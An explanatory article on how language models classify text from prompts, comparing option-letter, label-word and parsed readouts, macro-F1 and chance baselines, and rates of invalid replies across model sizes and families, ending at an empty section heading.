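# Prompted classification with small and large language models: how accuracy depends on model size and family

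## How a language model classifies text from a prompt

Text classification means sorting texts into named categories, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative reviews, or 77 kinds of bank enquiry. The long-established method is to train a statistical model on texts that people have already labelled. This works well where labelled texts are plentiful, but less well where an expert has to read each text to label it. Prompted classification instead uses a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The user describes the task, lists the categories and pastes in the text, and the model's continuation gives the category. According to *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026), the main attraction of this method is that it needs few or no labelled examples. However, the categories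 must have meaningful names or criteria that someone can write down.

Accuracy depends heavily on the model. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 the same style of multiple-choice prompt on 22 English datasets. The smallest, Google's Gemma-3-270m, chose the right label 31% of the time on average, and the largest, Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion parameters, did so 71% of the time. Size explains only part of the difference. Qwen3-4B reached 70%, while Phi-4-mini, which is almost the same size but from a different maker, reached 47%.

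A low score can have several causes. The model may misinterpret the text. It may interpret the text well enough but not use the category definitions. It may choose the right category but phrase the answer in a form that the user's software rejects. Or the software may extract the answer in a way that misrepresents the model's probabilities. The remedies are, respectively, a larger model, a better prompt, a restriction on the output, and a few changed lines of code, so anyone who wants to use a small model needs to know which failure caused its low score.

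### One review, step by step

Suppose a user wants to know whether customers like a product, and one review reads: "The battery died after two days, but the shop refunded me at once." The prompt contains an instruction, the text, and a label set, which is the list of allowed answers, here "positive" and "negative". A careful user also defines the labels, for instance by stating that "negative" covers any complaint about the product, whatever the customer thinks of the shop. Without that rule, either label could fit this review. Human annotators take such rules from a codebook, a document of definitions, rules and examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends basing the prompt on the same codebook.

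Most current systems divide the prompt into a system message, which describes the task, and a user message, which holds the text. In *System1-Arena* (2026), a typical example, the system message tells the model that it is a classifier and should reply only with a label, and the user message gives the input, a question and the lettered options. Software then wraps both messages in the model's chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where each message starts. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the model's reply. Aarab ends the prompt with the words "The correct option is letter", which makes a letter the natural continuation.

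The model receives all this as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. By the rule of thumb that Fang and colleagues give, a paragraph of 100 words comes to 120 to 150 tokens. At the end of the prompt the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Fang and colleagues explain the calculation as a very large logistic regression. The model turns the prompt into a long list of numerical features, *h*, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights, *w*, that belongs to each token:

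P(next token = *i*) = exp(*w*ᵢ · *h*) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h*)

The probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary add up to 1. Suppose A stands for "positive" and B for "negative", and the model assigns 0.24 to A and 0.56 to B after the review. The remaining 0.20 is spread over other tokens, such as "The" or a line break. These probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, so a likely token may still be the wrong label.

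The weights in this formula, together with the far larger number that produce *h*, are the model's parameters. Model size is usually measured by parameter count, but a model can have more than one count. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 describes a family of open-weight models, which share a design and have weights that anyone can download and run. The largest has 30.7 billion parameters. E2B has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion including its lookup tables. Another model, 26B A4B, stores 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, so it runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. Here, "small model" means one with fewer than about 10 billion parameters in total, unless a study's definition differs.

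Training matters as well as size. A base model has learned only to continue text, so its prompt has to be text that the label would naturally follow, such as a review followed by "Sentiment:". Instruction tuning is further training that teaches the model to do what a prompt asks, so the user can ask the question directly. Developers often release both versions, with "it" or "Instruct" in the name of the instruction-tuned one.

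The prompt for the battery review is zero-shot, because it contains no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt places a few labelled reviews before the new one, often formatted as earlier exchanges between a user and the model. These examples make the prompt longer but don't change the model's weights. Proboszcz and Cichosz warn that when all the examples share a label, the model may repeat that label regardless of the new text.

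A readout is the method for turning the model's probabilities into a prediction. Option-letter scoring picks the letter with the highest probability, which is B for the review. This is convenient because a letter is normally a single token, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) confirmed for the letters A to J in all its main models. Label-word scoring compares the probabilities of the label names instead. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) applied the same idea to longer answers by averaging over each answer's tokens. The third readout, parsing generated text, searches the model's written reply for a label.

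Parsing works only if the reply is valid, meaning that the software can extract exactly one allowed label from it. Proboszcz and Cichosz asked four models to answer yes or no on whether a medical article belonged in a review, and one reply ended "I'd say: Maybe." Invalid replies made up at most 0.03% of the total for any combination of dataset and prompt. The researchers counted them as "no", the more common answer in all their datasets, which would have affected the scores if invalid replies had been frequent.

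The last step is to compare the parsed label with the label a person gave, often called the gold label. If the annotator followed the rule about complaints, the gold label for the battery review is "negative", and the model's answer counts as correct.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

Fang and colleagues give a small real example in full. A model rated how specific students' study goals were, from 0 (vague) to 2 (fully specific), in ten conversations that experts had also rated. The table shows how often the model and the experts gave each rating and how often they agreed.

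| Rating | Given by model | Given by experts | Coincided | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts with the right label, here 3 out of 10. Precision belongs to a single class: of the texts to which the model gave a label, the share that deserved it. Recall is the reverse, the share of the texts deserving a label that received it. The model found both of the fully specific goals (recall 1.00), but only by handing out the top rating seven times (precision 0.29). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a form that needs only the counts:

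F1 of a class = 2 × coincided / (given by model + given by experts)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, which here is (0 + 0.22 + 0.44) / 3 = 0.22. Opitz points out that some papers use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and that the two measures can differ by as much as 0.5.

The ten ratings also show that a low score reveals little about its cause. In all seven errors, the model's rating was one point too high. The prompt had named the scale without defining its points, and in one explanation the model credited a goal for being measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities in the researchers' scheme. After several revisions of the prompt, agreement with the experts rose from 0.222 to 0.894 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Most of the original shortfall therefore seems to have come from the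 instructions, although ten conversations are very few, and Fang and colleagues caution that a prompt looks better than it is on the texts used to refine it.

Aarab chose macro-F1 as the main measure because it gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. In one of the 22 datasets, the task is to decide whether a social media post is sexist, and few of the posts are. BERT-large, an older model with no training for this kind of task, scored 91% accuracy there but a macro-F1 of only 0.48, because nearly all of its correct answers were "not sexist".

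### What a model can score without reading the text

A macro-F1 of 0.48 reflects skill only if it is higher than the score of a classifier that ignores the text. There are two simple ways to build such a classifier.

The first is to give every text the same label. If there are *n* classes of equal size, that label is right for 1/*n* of the texts. Its precision is then 1/*n* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2/(*n* + 1). Every other class has an F1 of zero, so the average over all classes is 2/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which is 1/3 for two classes and 1/6 for three.

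The second strategy is to guess at random, with equal chances for each label. Precision and recall are then both about 1/*n* in every class, so macro-F1 is also about 1/*n*, which is 1/2 for two classes and 1/3 for three. Both strategies get 1/*n* of the texts right, so accuracy does not distinguish them.

| Classes of equal size | Accuracy, either strategy | Macro-F1, always one label | Macro-F1, random guessing |
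|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 77 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

These floors change when the classes are unequal in size. With two classes, always choosing the more common label gives a macro-F1 of *p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is that label's share of the texts. *The 2025 PNPL Competition* (2025), a contest on detecting speech from brain recordings, reports 45.3% for this strategy on its data, which implies a majority share of about 83%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) shows that uniform guessing has an accuracy of 1/*n* regardless of class balance, but its macro-F1 drops from 0.50 with two equal classes to about 0.40 with a 90/10 split. Some studies report F1 for the positive class alone, which has a different floor. *MoVa* (2025), a study of classifying moral values in text,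 shows that if random guesses are positive as often as the true labels are, F1 equals the share of positives, which is 0.19 in its data.

A prompt can also score well by luck, particularly when a user tries several and keeps the best. On 100 texts with two classes, one random guesser averages 50% accuracy, but the best of ten independent guessers averages about 58%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* proposes this expected maximum as a fairer baseline for a prompt chosen this way.

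The floors help explain some odd results in Aarab's tables. The task in the TrueTeacher dataset is to judge whether a summary is faithful to a news article, and the two classes are nearly equal in size. Qwen3-8B scored a macro-F1 of 0.34, and Gemma-3-270m, with about a thirtieth of the parameters, scored 0.44. Neither did better than chance, with accuracies of 51% and 50%. Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 was almost exactly at the floor for a constant answer, a pattern known as single-label collapse, while the smaller model spread its wrong answers over both labels and came closer to the floor for random guessing. Qwen3-8B's average precision of 0.25 also fits this pattern: about 0.5 for the label it gave, and zero for the one it never or hardly ever gave. On film reviews, with the same style of prompt and the same readout, Qwen3-8B scored 0.94.

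## Option letters, label words and generated answers

Aarab's published scores for language models all come from the probabilities of option letters. Comparing the probabilities of the words "positive" and "negative" instead could give different accuracies for the same models and reviews. The change tends to be larger for small models than for large ones, so the measured gap between them depends partly on how the answer is read from the model.

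### The formulas

Option-letter scoring needs one number per option. If the prompt gives label *k* the letter *a*ₖ, and *v* is a token's raw score (the *w* · *h* of the earlier formula), then

P(label *k*) = exp(*v*(*a*ₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(*v*(*a*ⱼ))

The sum covers only the option letters, so no other token affects the result. For the battery review, where A had a probability of 0.24 and B 0.56, the formula gives 0.30 for "positive" and 0.70 for "negative".

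Label-word scoring takes more work, because many label names are several tokens long. The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

summed score = ln P(*t*₁) + ln P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + ln P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

Every extra token can only lower this sum, which puts long names at a disadvantage. A common remedy is to divide by the length:

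length-normalised score = summed score / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens or, in some software, the number of characters. Another remedy compares the name's probability after the text with its prior, meaning its probability when the model has not seen the text:

prior-normalised score = ln [ P(name | prompt with the text) / P(name | bare prompt) ]

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, use the single word "Answer:" as the bare prompt.

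Parsing generated text doesn't use such a score. The model usually writes the most probable token at each step, and the rule for finding a label in the reply must be chosen carefully. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) search for the longest label name first, because a search for "positive" would also match "very positive".

### One review, two answers

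Suppose a shop sorts its reviews by topic, and two of its labels are "service" and "product fault". After the battery review, the model gives the token "service" a probability of 0.20 and the token "product" 0.15. The probability of "fault" after "product" is 0.80, so the full label "product fault" has a probability of 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. After the bare prompt, "service" has a probability of 0.010 and "product fault" 0.001.

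| Readout | "service" | "product fault" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | −1.61 | −2.12 | service |
| Divided by number of tokens | −1.61 | −1.06 | product fault |
| Divided by number of tokens, decision tokens only | −1.61 | −1.90 | service |
| Compared with the prior | 3.00 | 4.79 | product fault |

Every row uses the same model and review. Dividing by length helps "product fault" because its second token, "fault", is easy to predict, but a word that almost always follows "product" carries little information about the review. Cook and Song therefore propose counting only decision tokens, those where more than one label is still possible. "Fault" is then not counted, and "service" again scores highest. A human reader might well prefer "product fault", but with slightly different numbers the same formulas would favour a worse label.

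No formula is best on every task. Gu and colleagues compared four versions on 15 base models. For every model, dividing by the number of characters worked best on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, and normalising by the prior worked best on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions.

In ordinary classification, the choice between summed and length-normalised scores usually matters less. With plain-text answers, dividing by the number of tokens instead of summing changed average accuracy by at most one percentage point for ten of the eleven models Cook and Song tested. The exceptions came mostly from answers in JSON, a data format that wraps the label in quotation marks and braces. Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy was 69.6% with summed scores and 50.8% with length-normalised ones. Counting only decision tokens raised the length-normalised accuracy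 to 71.3%, which suggests that the predictable tokens had distorted it.

### Labels that are likely before the model sees the text

The prior matters because a model can give the listed wording of the right answer a low probability even when it would produce that answer in other words. Gu and colleagues give the example of an option called "Whirlpool bath". A model would more likely write "Bathtub", which takes probability away from the listed option. Different wordings of one answer compete for the same probability, a problem that Ari Holtzman and colleagues named surface form competition in 2021. Dividing by the prior compensates for it, because an unusual phrase is improbable with or without the question.

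Label sets contain many names that models are unlikely to write on their own. One example is "misc.forsale", a category in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old forum posts. Listing the labels in the prompt should reduce the problem, since the model can then copy the name.

Models also have prior preferences among letters and common words. In 2021 Zihao Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which runs the prompt once with a blank or meaningless text and divides each label's probability by its probability in that run. For the battery review, B is 2.3 times as probable as A. If B were 3 times as probable as A for a blank review, the correction would change the prediction to A. This helps if the model favours B whatever the text, but does harm if the blank text happens to draw an unusual response. Gu and colleagues did not correct the answers "yes" and "no" on one of their datasets,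 arguing that a competent model should handle such common words without correction.

### Why weak models struggle with letters

To answer with a letter, a model has to judge the text, find the matching option in the prompt, and produce the letter in front of that option. Researchers call the last step symbol binding. For example, "B" is a natural next token after a complaint only because the prompt placed B beside "negative". The model also has to overcome any bias toward a particular letter, such as A, or a particular position, such as the first option.

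Base models learn to answer with option letters during training, and some learn it late. Gu and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The model guessed at random with letters until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, though it was already scoring above chance with label words. After that, it scored higher with letters than with label words.

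The same pattern appeared across their 15 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions with four options, eight of the weaker models were near chance with letters but above it with label words. The strongest model, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with label words. Among the models in between, size did not reliably predict which format worked better. StableLM2-1.6B did better with letters, at 50.6%, while Falcon-7B, with more than four times as many parameters, did better with label words.

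Published rankings can therefore depend on the readout. On ARC-Challenge, one leaderboard that used label words put Llama2-13B at 59.4% and Llama3-8B at 60.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. The developer of both models used letters and reported 67.6% for Llama2-13B and 78.6% for Llama3-8B, a gap of 11 points. Gu and colleagues recommend running both readouts and keeping the better score for each model.

Position preference is easiest to see when a researcher reverses the options. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports this comparison for eight instruction-tuned models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one test, the models chose between a correct answer and an invented one, with the correct answer always first. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in the reverse order. TinyLlama-1.1B favored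 the second option, scoring 18.8% and 80.2%. Averaged over both orders, each model scored about 49%, which is chance, so the first order alone would overstate SmolLM2-135M's accuracy.

On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, however, four of the eight small models did better with letters than with label words: both Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B. SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama-1.1B fell to chance with letters. The models received the questions as plain text without a chat template, which is unusual for instruction-tuned models, so the letter scores may be lower than in normal use.

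Many people quantize small models, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, and this can change a model's position preference. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 significantly changed how often all eight models picked the first option. For SmolLM2-1.7B on the test with invented answers, 4-bit weights appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 points with length-normalised label words and to lower it by 13.6 points with letters in the original order. Averaging over two orders reduced the apparent loss to 7.3 points. The two readouts still gave different results for the effect of quantization when Abbas and colleagues rotated every option through every position, so position preference explains only part of the difference.

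### The same model can pass one letter test and fail another

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, found that the same model can use letters in some cases and not in others. They tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy without solved examples, first averaged over all 22 models and then for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B.

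| Task | Options | Letters, 22 models | Words, 22 models | Letters, Llama 3.2 3B | Words, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 4 | 89.1% | 62.6% | 88.1% | 65.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 63.6% | 40.1% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 5 | 69.4% | 39.7% | 73.9% | 49.1% |
| HellaSwag (continue a scene) | 4 | 34.4% | 70.8% | 34.5% | 70.0% |
| PIQA (practical know-how) | 2 | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
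| WinoGrande (fill a gap) | 2 | 58.1% | 65.6% | 53.3% | 63.7% |

Models scored higher with letters when they had to compare answers to a question, and higher with label words when they had to continue a text. By 2026, even a small model could use letters on some tasks. The base version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 67% on ARC-Easy with letters and 55% with words. The base version of Mistral Small, a much larger model with 24 billion parameters, scored 98% on ARC-Easy with letters but 25% on HellaSwag, which is chance. One solved example raised its HellaSwag score to 75%, so the model evidently could match letters to options but had not done so with the original prompt.

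Lee and colleagues used intuition to write linguistic rules for which questions suit which format, then trained a selector on them. On OpenBookQA, each of the 22 models did worse with this selector than with its better single format, by 17 points on average. A selector trained on the models' own results did much better, with gains of 6 to 7 points on the three continuation tasks. But those gains are hard to interpret because the researchers list the position of the correct answer among the selector's inputs. If a model always replies A, a selector given this position could raise accuracy by choosing the letter format whenever A is correct.

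The experiments so far changed both the answer format and whether the prompt listed the options. The prompt listed all of them when the model answered with a letter, but none when the software scored each label word separately. A typical classification prompt lists the label names in either case, so any advantage of letters on the comparison tasks may not carry over to classification, even though sorting texts into categories resembles those tasks more than the continuation tasks.

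### Eleven models, with the labels always in view

Cook and Song kept the list of labels in the prompt and varied how the model had to answer. They tested eleven instruction-tuned open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without solved examples or written reasoning. Their five English datasets cover a wide range of label sets:

- FEVER has 3 labels, for whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it.
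- SST-5 has 5 labels for the sentiment of film reviews.
- 20 Newsgroups has 20 forum topics.
- Banking77 has 77 kinds of bank enquiry.
- CLINC150 has 151 labels for requests to a virtual assistant, including one for requests that fit nowhere else.

In the letter condition, each label had a single-token identifier in front of it, and the model had to answer with that identifier. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. "Written name" means the model generated its answer freely and software parsed it. "Scored name" is the summed label-word score, and "scored letter" is option-letter scoring. The last column is for option-letter scoring inside a JSON reply.

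| Model | Written name | Scored name | Scored letter | Loss from letters (points) | Scored letter, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.5% | 22.0% | 19.1% | 2.9 | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7% | 49.4% | 34.1% | 15.3 | 42.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 64.5% | 63.9% | 54.5% | 9.4 | 59.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.8% | 72.9% | 67.1% | 5.8 | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.3% | 6.9 | 66.8% |
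| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.1% | 68.2% | 59.7% | 8.5 | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.6% | 70.6% | 61.6% | 9.0 | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 75.1% | 75.1% | 71.0% | 4.1 | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.2% | 2.9 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.1% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 0.6 | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.9% | 75.0% | 71.8% | 3.2 | 71.8% |

Generating the label name gave almost the same accuracy as scoring it for every model except Llama 3.2 1B. Option letters gave lower accuracy than label names for all eleven models. Excluding the two Llama models, the average loss was 3 to 6 points, depending on the output format.

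Larger models generally lose less accuracy when the software scores letters instead of names. Gemma 4 31B lost almost nothing, while Gemma 4 E2B lost 9.4 points. There are exceptions: Qwen3 8B lost more than the smaller Qwen3.5 4B, and Qwen3 32B lost slightly more than Qwen3 14B. Scoring letters therefore tends to exaggerate the advantage of large models. Gemma 4 31B leads Gemma 4 E2B by 16 points with names and by 25 with letters. About a third of the 25-point gap comes from the form of the answer, but in a study that used only letters, all of it would appear to come from the models.

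Llama 3.2 1B had an accuracy below 30% with every method of reading out its answer that Cook and Song tried, so its main problem must arise earlier, in how it processes the task or the labels.

The models appear to lose accuracy because they have to answer with a symbol, whichever way the software collects it. Reading only the first token does not seem to be the cause. When the models wrote their letter freely, accuracy was within about one point of the letter-scoring result for ten of the eleven. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that the most probable letter at the first position can differ from the answer in the finished reply. This can happen when an instruction-tuned model would open with a phrase such as "The answer is", which leaves little probability for the letters. The prompts here demanded a bare answer, which makes such an opening less likely.

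Cook and Song used one prompt for each combination of method and dataset, so a better-worded letter prompt might have reduced the loss in accuracy. With 77 or 151 labels, there are more labels than letters in the alphabet, so some identifiers must have been less familiar than A or B. Because the letter results are averages over all five datasets, they do not show whether accuracy would fall as much on a task with two or three labels.

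Letters are still faster, since they need only one step of computation per text, and they separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as full names did. Scoring names by decision tokens narrows the speed gap, taking 88% to 96% fewer steps than full-name scoring on the three largest label sets. For a small model, names are the safer default, and anyone who needs the speed of letters should first compare the two on a sample of labelled texts.

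### Did letters hide what Llama 3.2 3B can do?

Llama 3.2 3B had the largest loss in that table, which casts doubt on one of the stranger results in Aarab's benchmark. The model averaged a macro-F1 of 0.46 on six sentiment datasets, five of which had only two classes. It classified 54% of Amazon reviews and 51% of short Rotten Tomatoes film reviews correctly, both close to chance. These texts are easy to classify; an older classifier with 406 million parameters scored 93% on the same Amazon reviews. Llama 3.2 3B also did far better on tasks that look harder, placing 68% of news items in the right one of four categories and 50% of passages from presidential speeches in the right one of 21 policy topics.

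A model that can tell 21 policy topics apart should be able to tell praise from complaint, so the readout is a likely cause of its errors. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest this. With option letters, this model scored 88% on four-option science questions but only 53% on WinoGrande, which has two options. Using label words instead raised the WinoGrande score by ten points.

A fixed preference for one letter would not explain the scores by itself, however. If "positive" always had the same letter, a model that always chose one letter would have a macro-F1 near 0.33. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.51 on the Amazon reviews, close to what random guessing would give. A constant letter could produce that result only if the order of the options varied from text to text, and the scoring appendix does not mention any shuffling.

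The code may also have compared the wrong tokens. Gu and colleagues note that most models have separate tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space. In Aarab's prompt, the options start on new lines, but the prompt ends in the middle of a sentence, where a letter would normally follow a space. If the code looked up the token without the space, it compared tokens that the model would rarely produce there. But Qwen3-4B scored 94% on the Amazon reviews with the same procedure, so such an error would have to affect some model families much more than others.

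The published results are not enough to settle this question. Aarab scored every language model with letters only. Cook and Song tried Llama 3.2 3B with several readouts, but they used other datasets and reported its letter scores only as an average. Rerunning the model on the Amazon reviews with label names, and again with the letters swapped, would answer the question. Until then, the 0.46 is a score for the model combined with one particular letter prompt, and it is weak evidence that the model cannot recognise sentiment. The same doubt applies to Phi-4-mini's 62% accuracy on the Amazon reviews, and so to part of the wide gap between that model and Qwen3-4B.

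## Replies outside the label set, and what forcing a valid label repairs

Scoring option letters or label names always yields an allowed label, because the software compares only the listed options. Many users have to rely on written replies instead. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models through commercial services, and none of the services returned usable token probabilities. Without these probabilities, the software has to find a label in the reply, which may contain none or several.

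### What a failed reply looks like

Three other studies describe failed replies in detail. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (Martella, Martella et al., 2026) tested 26 models of up to 4 billion parameters on 228 data records, such as readings from a weather sensor. The models had to identify the standard format each record followed by giving a subject and a format name, both from a list in the prompt. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight Llama-based models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on classifying six threats to 5G networks. Each threat could have more than one label from STRIDE, a scheme of six kinds of threat such as spoofing and tampering. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros et al., 2026) had five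 open-weight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters and one hosted model rate London restaurant reviews on a five-point scale.

| Failure | Example | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Prose without a label | A reply that called two phone identifiers "two separate and distinct threats" and named no category | Pourhanifeh and colleagues |
| Invented label | "exceptionally_positive", on a scale that ended at "very_positive" | Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues |
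| Several labels where one is allowed | "neutral to very_positive" | Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues |
| Labels that contradict the explanation | The numbers of five categories, then "Spoofing is a Denial of Service threat" | Pourhanifeh and colleagues |
| Wrong field name | "datamodellename" instead of "datamodelname" | Martella and colleagues |
| Stray text in the answer field | 479 characters of broken JSON with text in several languages | Martella and colleagues |
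| Empty reply | No answer, because the model had used up its token allowance on reasoning | Ibrahim and Zaki |

Whether a reply counts as invalid depends on the rules for reading it as well as on the model. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used a parser that stripped formatting, accepted a reply if it found exactly one distinct label, and read "exceptionally_positive" as "positive". Pourhanifeh and colleagues were stricter. They checked every reply by hand and rejected any whose explanation contradicted its label. But they accepted one that gave clear labels and then cited a telecoms standard the researchers could not find, so a valid reply may contain false statements.

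Across all the models, Martella and colleagues found 117 replies that put the correct subject in the format field and the correct format name in the subject field. A few lines of code could repair these replies by swapping the two values.

A model can also refuse to answer, for instance when the text contains hate speech, but none of these four studies counts refusals separately. Pourhanifeh and colleagues saw no reply in which a model said it could not decide. Martella and colleagues invited models to answer "NA" if no listed format fitted. The correct subject was missing from the list for 30 of the 228 records, but the scoring gave no credit for "NA".

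### Failure rates by model

The table shows results for eleven of the models that Martella and colleagues tested. The last two columns are calculated from their published counts and leave out the 30 records that no model could get right.

| Model | Unusable replies, of 228 | Share unusable | Usable replies, of 198 | Both parts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 190 | 83% | 29 | 2 |
| CodeGemma 2B | 135 | 59% | 86 | 1 |
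| Phi 2.7B | 134 | 59% | 79 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 130 | 57% | 84 | 5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95 | 42% | 120 | 97 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 21 | 9% | 176 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0% | 198 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0% | 198 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 0% | 198 | 111 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0% | 198 | 141 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0% | 198 | 188 |

Model size does little to explain these rates. Four of the models have about 4 billion parameters, and 83%, 9%, 0% and 0% of their replies were unusable. Training matters more. The models trained to reason before answering failed on 32.5% of records on average, because some of their reasoning ended up in the answer fields. The small context window may also have contributed. Each model had only 2,048 tokens for the instructions, the list of formats, the record and the reply, so a long record could have left little room for the reply.

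In the 5G study, invalid replies were mostly a problem with the smaller models, and mostly when the prompt lacked the model's chat template. Without solved examples, leaving out the template raised the invalid share from 0% to 40% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 10% to 27% for Llama 3.2 1B, but only from 0% to 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. But Foundation-Sec-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on security texts, reached 42% when the prompt had solved examples and no template. Each model gave ten sampled replies for each of only six threats, so one awkward description can change these rates by up to 17 points.

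Invalid replies can be very rare when the task is simple and the label names are familiar. On the five-point scale for restaurant reviews, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues rejected 3.04% of replies from Ministral 3 8B, 0.06% from Qwen 3.6 35B, and none from Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 31B, Ornith 35B or the hosted GPT-5.2. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which makes replies more varied than Ministral's default of 0.15. The higher temperature may have raised Ministral's failure rate, but it doesn't account for all the failures. At a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always repeats its most probable reply, Ministral still gave no valid answer to eight of the 474 reviews in ten attempts at each.

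Large commercial models fail too. Ibrahim and Zaki gave each model 7,977 texts from 18 social science tasks and counted these invalid answers:

| Model | Invalid answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 392 | 4.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 375 | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 319 | 4.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 312 | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 217 | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 0.1% |

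Claude Fable 5.1 was among the strongest models in the study, yet it gave invalid answers 18 times as often as Opus 5 from the same company. Gemma 4 31B gave 217 invalid answers here but none in 14,220 replies about London restaurants. The failure rate therefore depends on the prompt and the task as well as the model. The researchers used prompts from 2023 and added a line asking for a confidence score, so some models might do better with a prompt written for them.

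### Separating validity from accuracy

If an invalid reply counts as an error, a model's score has two factors:

observed accuracy = share of valid replies × accuracy among valid replies

Suppose model A gives a valid reply to 60% of texts and 80% of those replies are right, while model B always gives a valid reply and is right 55% of the time. If invalid replies count as wrong, A scores 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 and B scores 0.55, so B looks better. If a better parser recovers a label from every invalid reply, and these labels are as accurate as the rest, A's score rises to 0.80 and the ranking reverses.

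The edge study contains nearly this case. Qwen3 1.7B gave usable replies to 120 of the 198 answerable records and got 97 of them right, so it scored 0.61 × 0.81 = 0.49. Qwen2.5 3B had no unusable replies and scored 0.56. To overtake it, Qwen3 1.7B would need to get more than 14 of the other 78 records right, or about 18%. That is a low threshold for a model that was right in 81% of its usable replies, even if the records it failed on were harder than average.

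A better parser would probably help little with the other models that had many failures. Only two of Phi-3.5's 29 usable replies to answerable records were right, although Martella and colleagues attribute its score to a failure to follow instructions rather than a failure to understand the records. Phi-3.5 also produced the reply with the misspelled field name. That reply gave a weather format for a record about public transport, so a parser that accepted the misspelling would have recovered a wrong answer. The 29 usable replies may not be typical of what the model would have answered had it always followed the instructions, but they don't suggest that it understood the records. The results are similar for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which got 5 out of 84 right, and CodeGemma 2B, which got 1 out of 86.

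Reading some of the rejected replies is the quickest way to find out which case applies. If a person can see the right label in most of them, the problem is the parser or the format. If the label is absent or wrong, the user needs a different prompt or model.

### Counting invalid replies as errors or leaving them out

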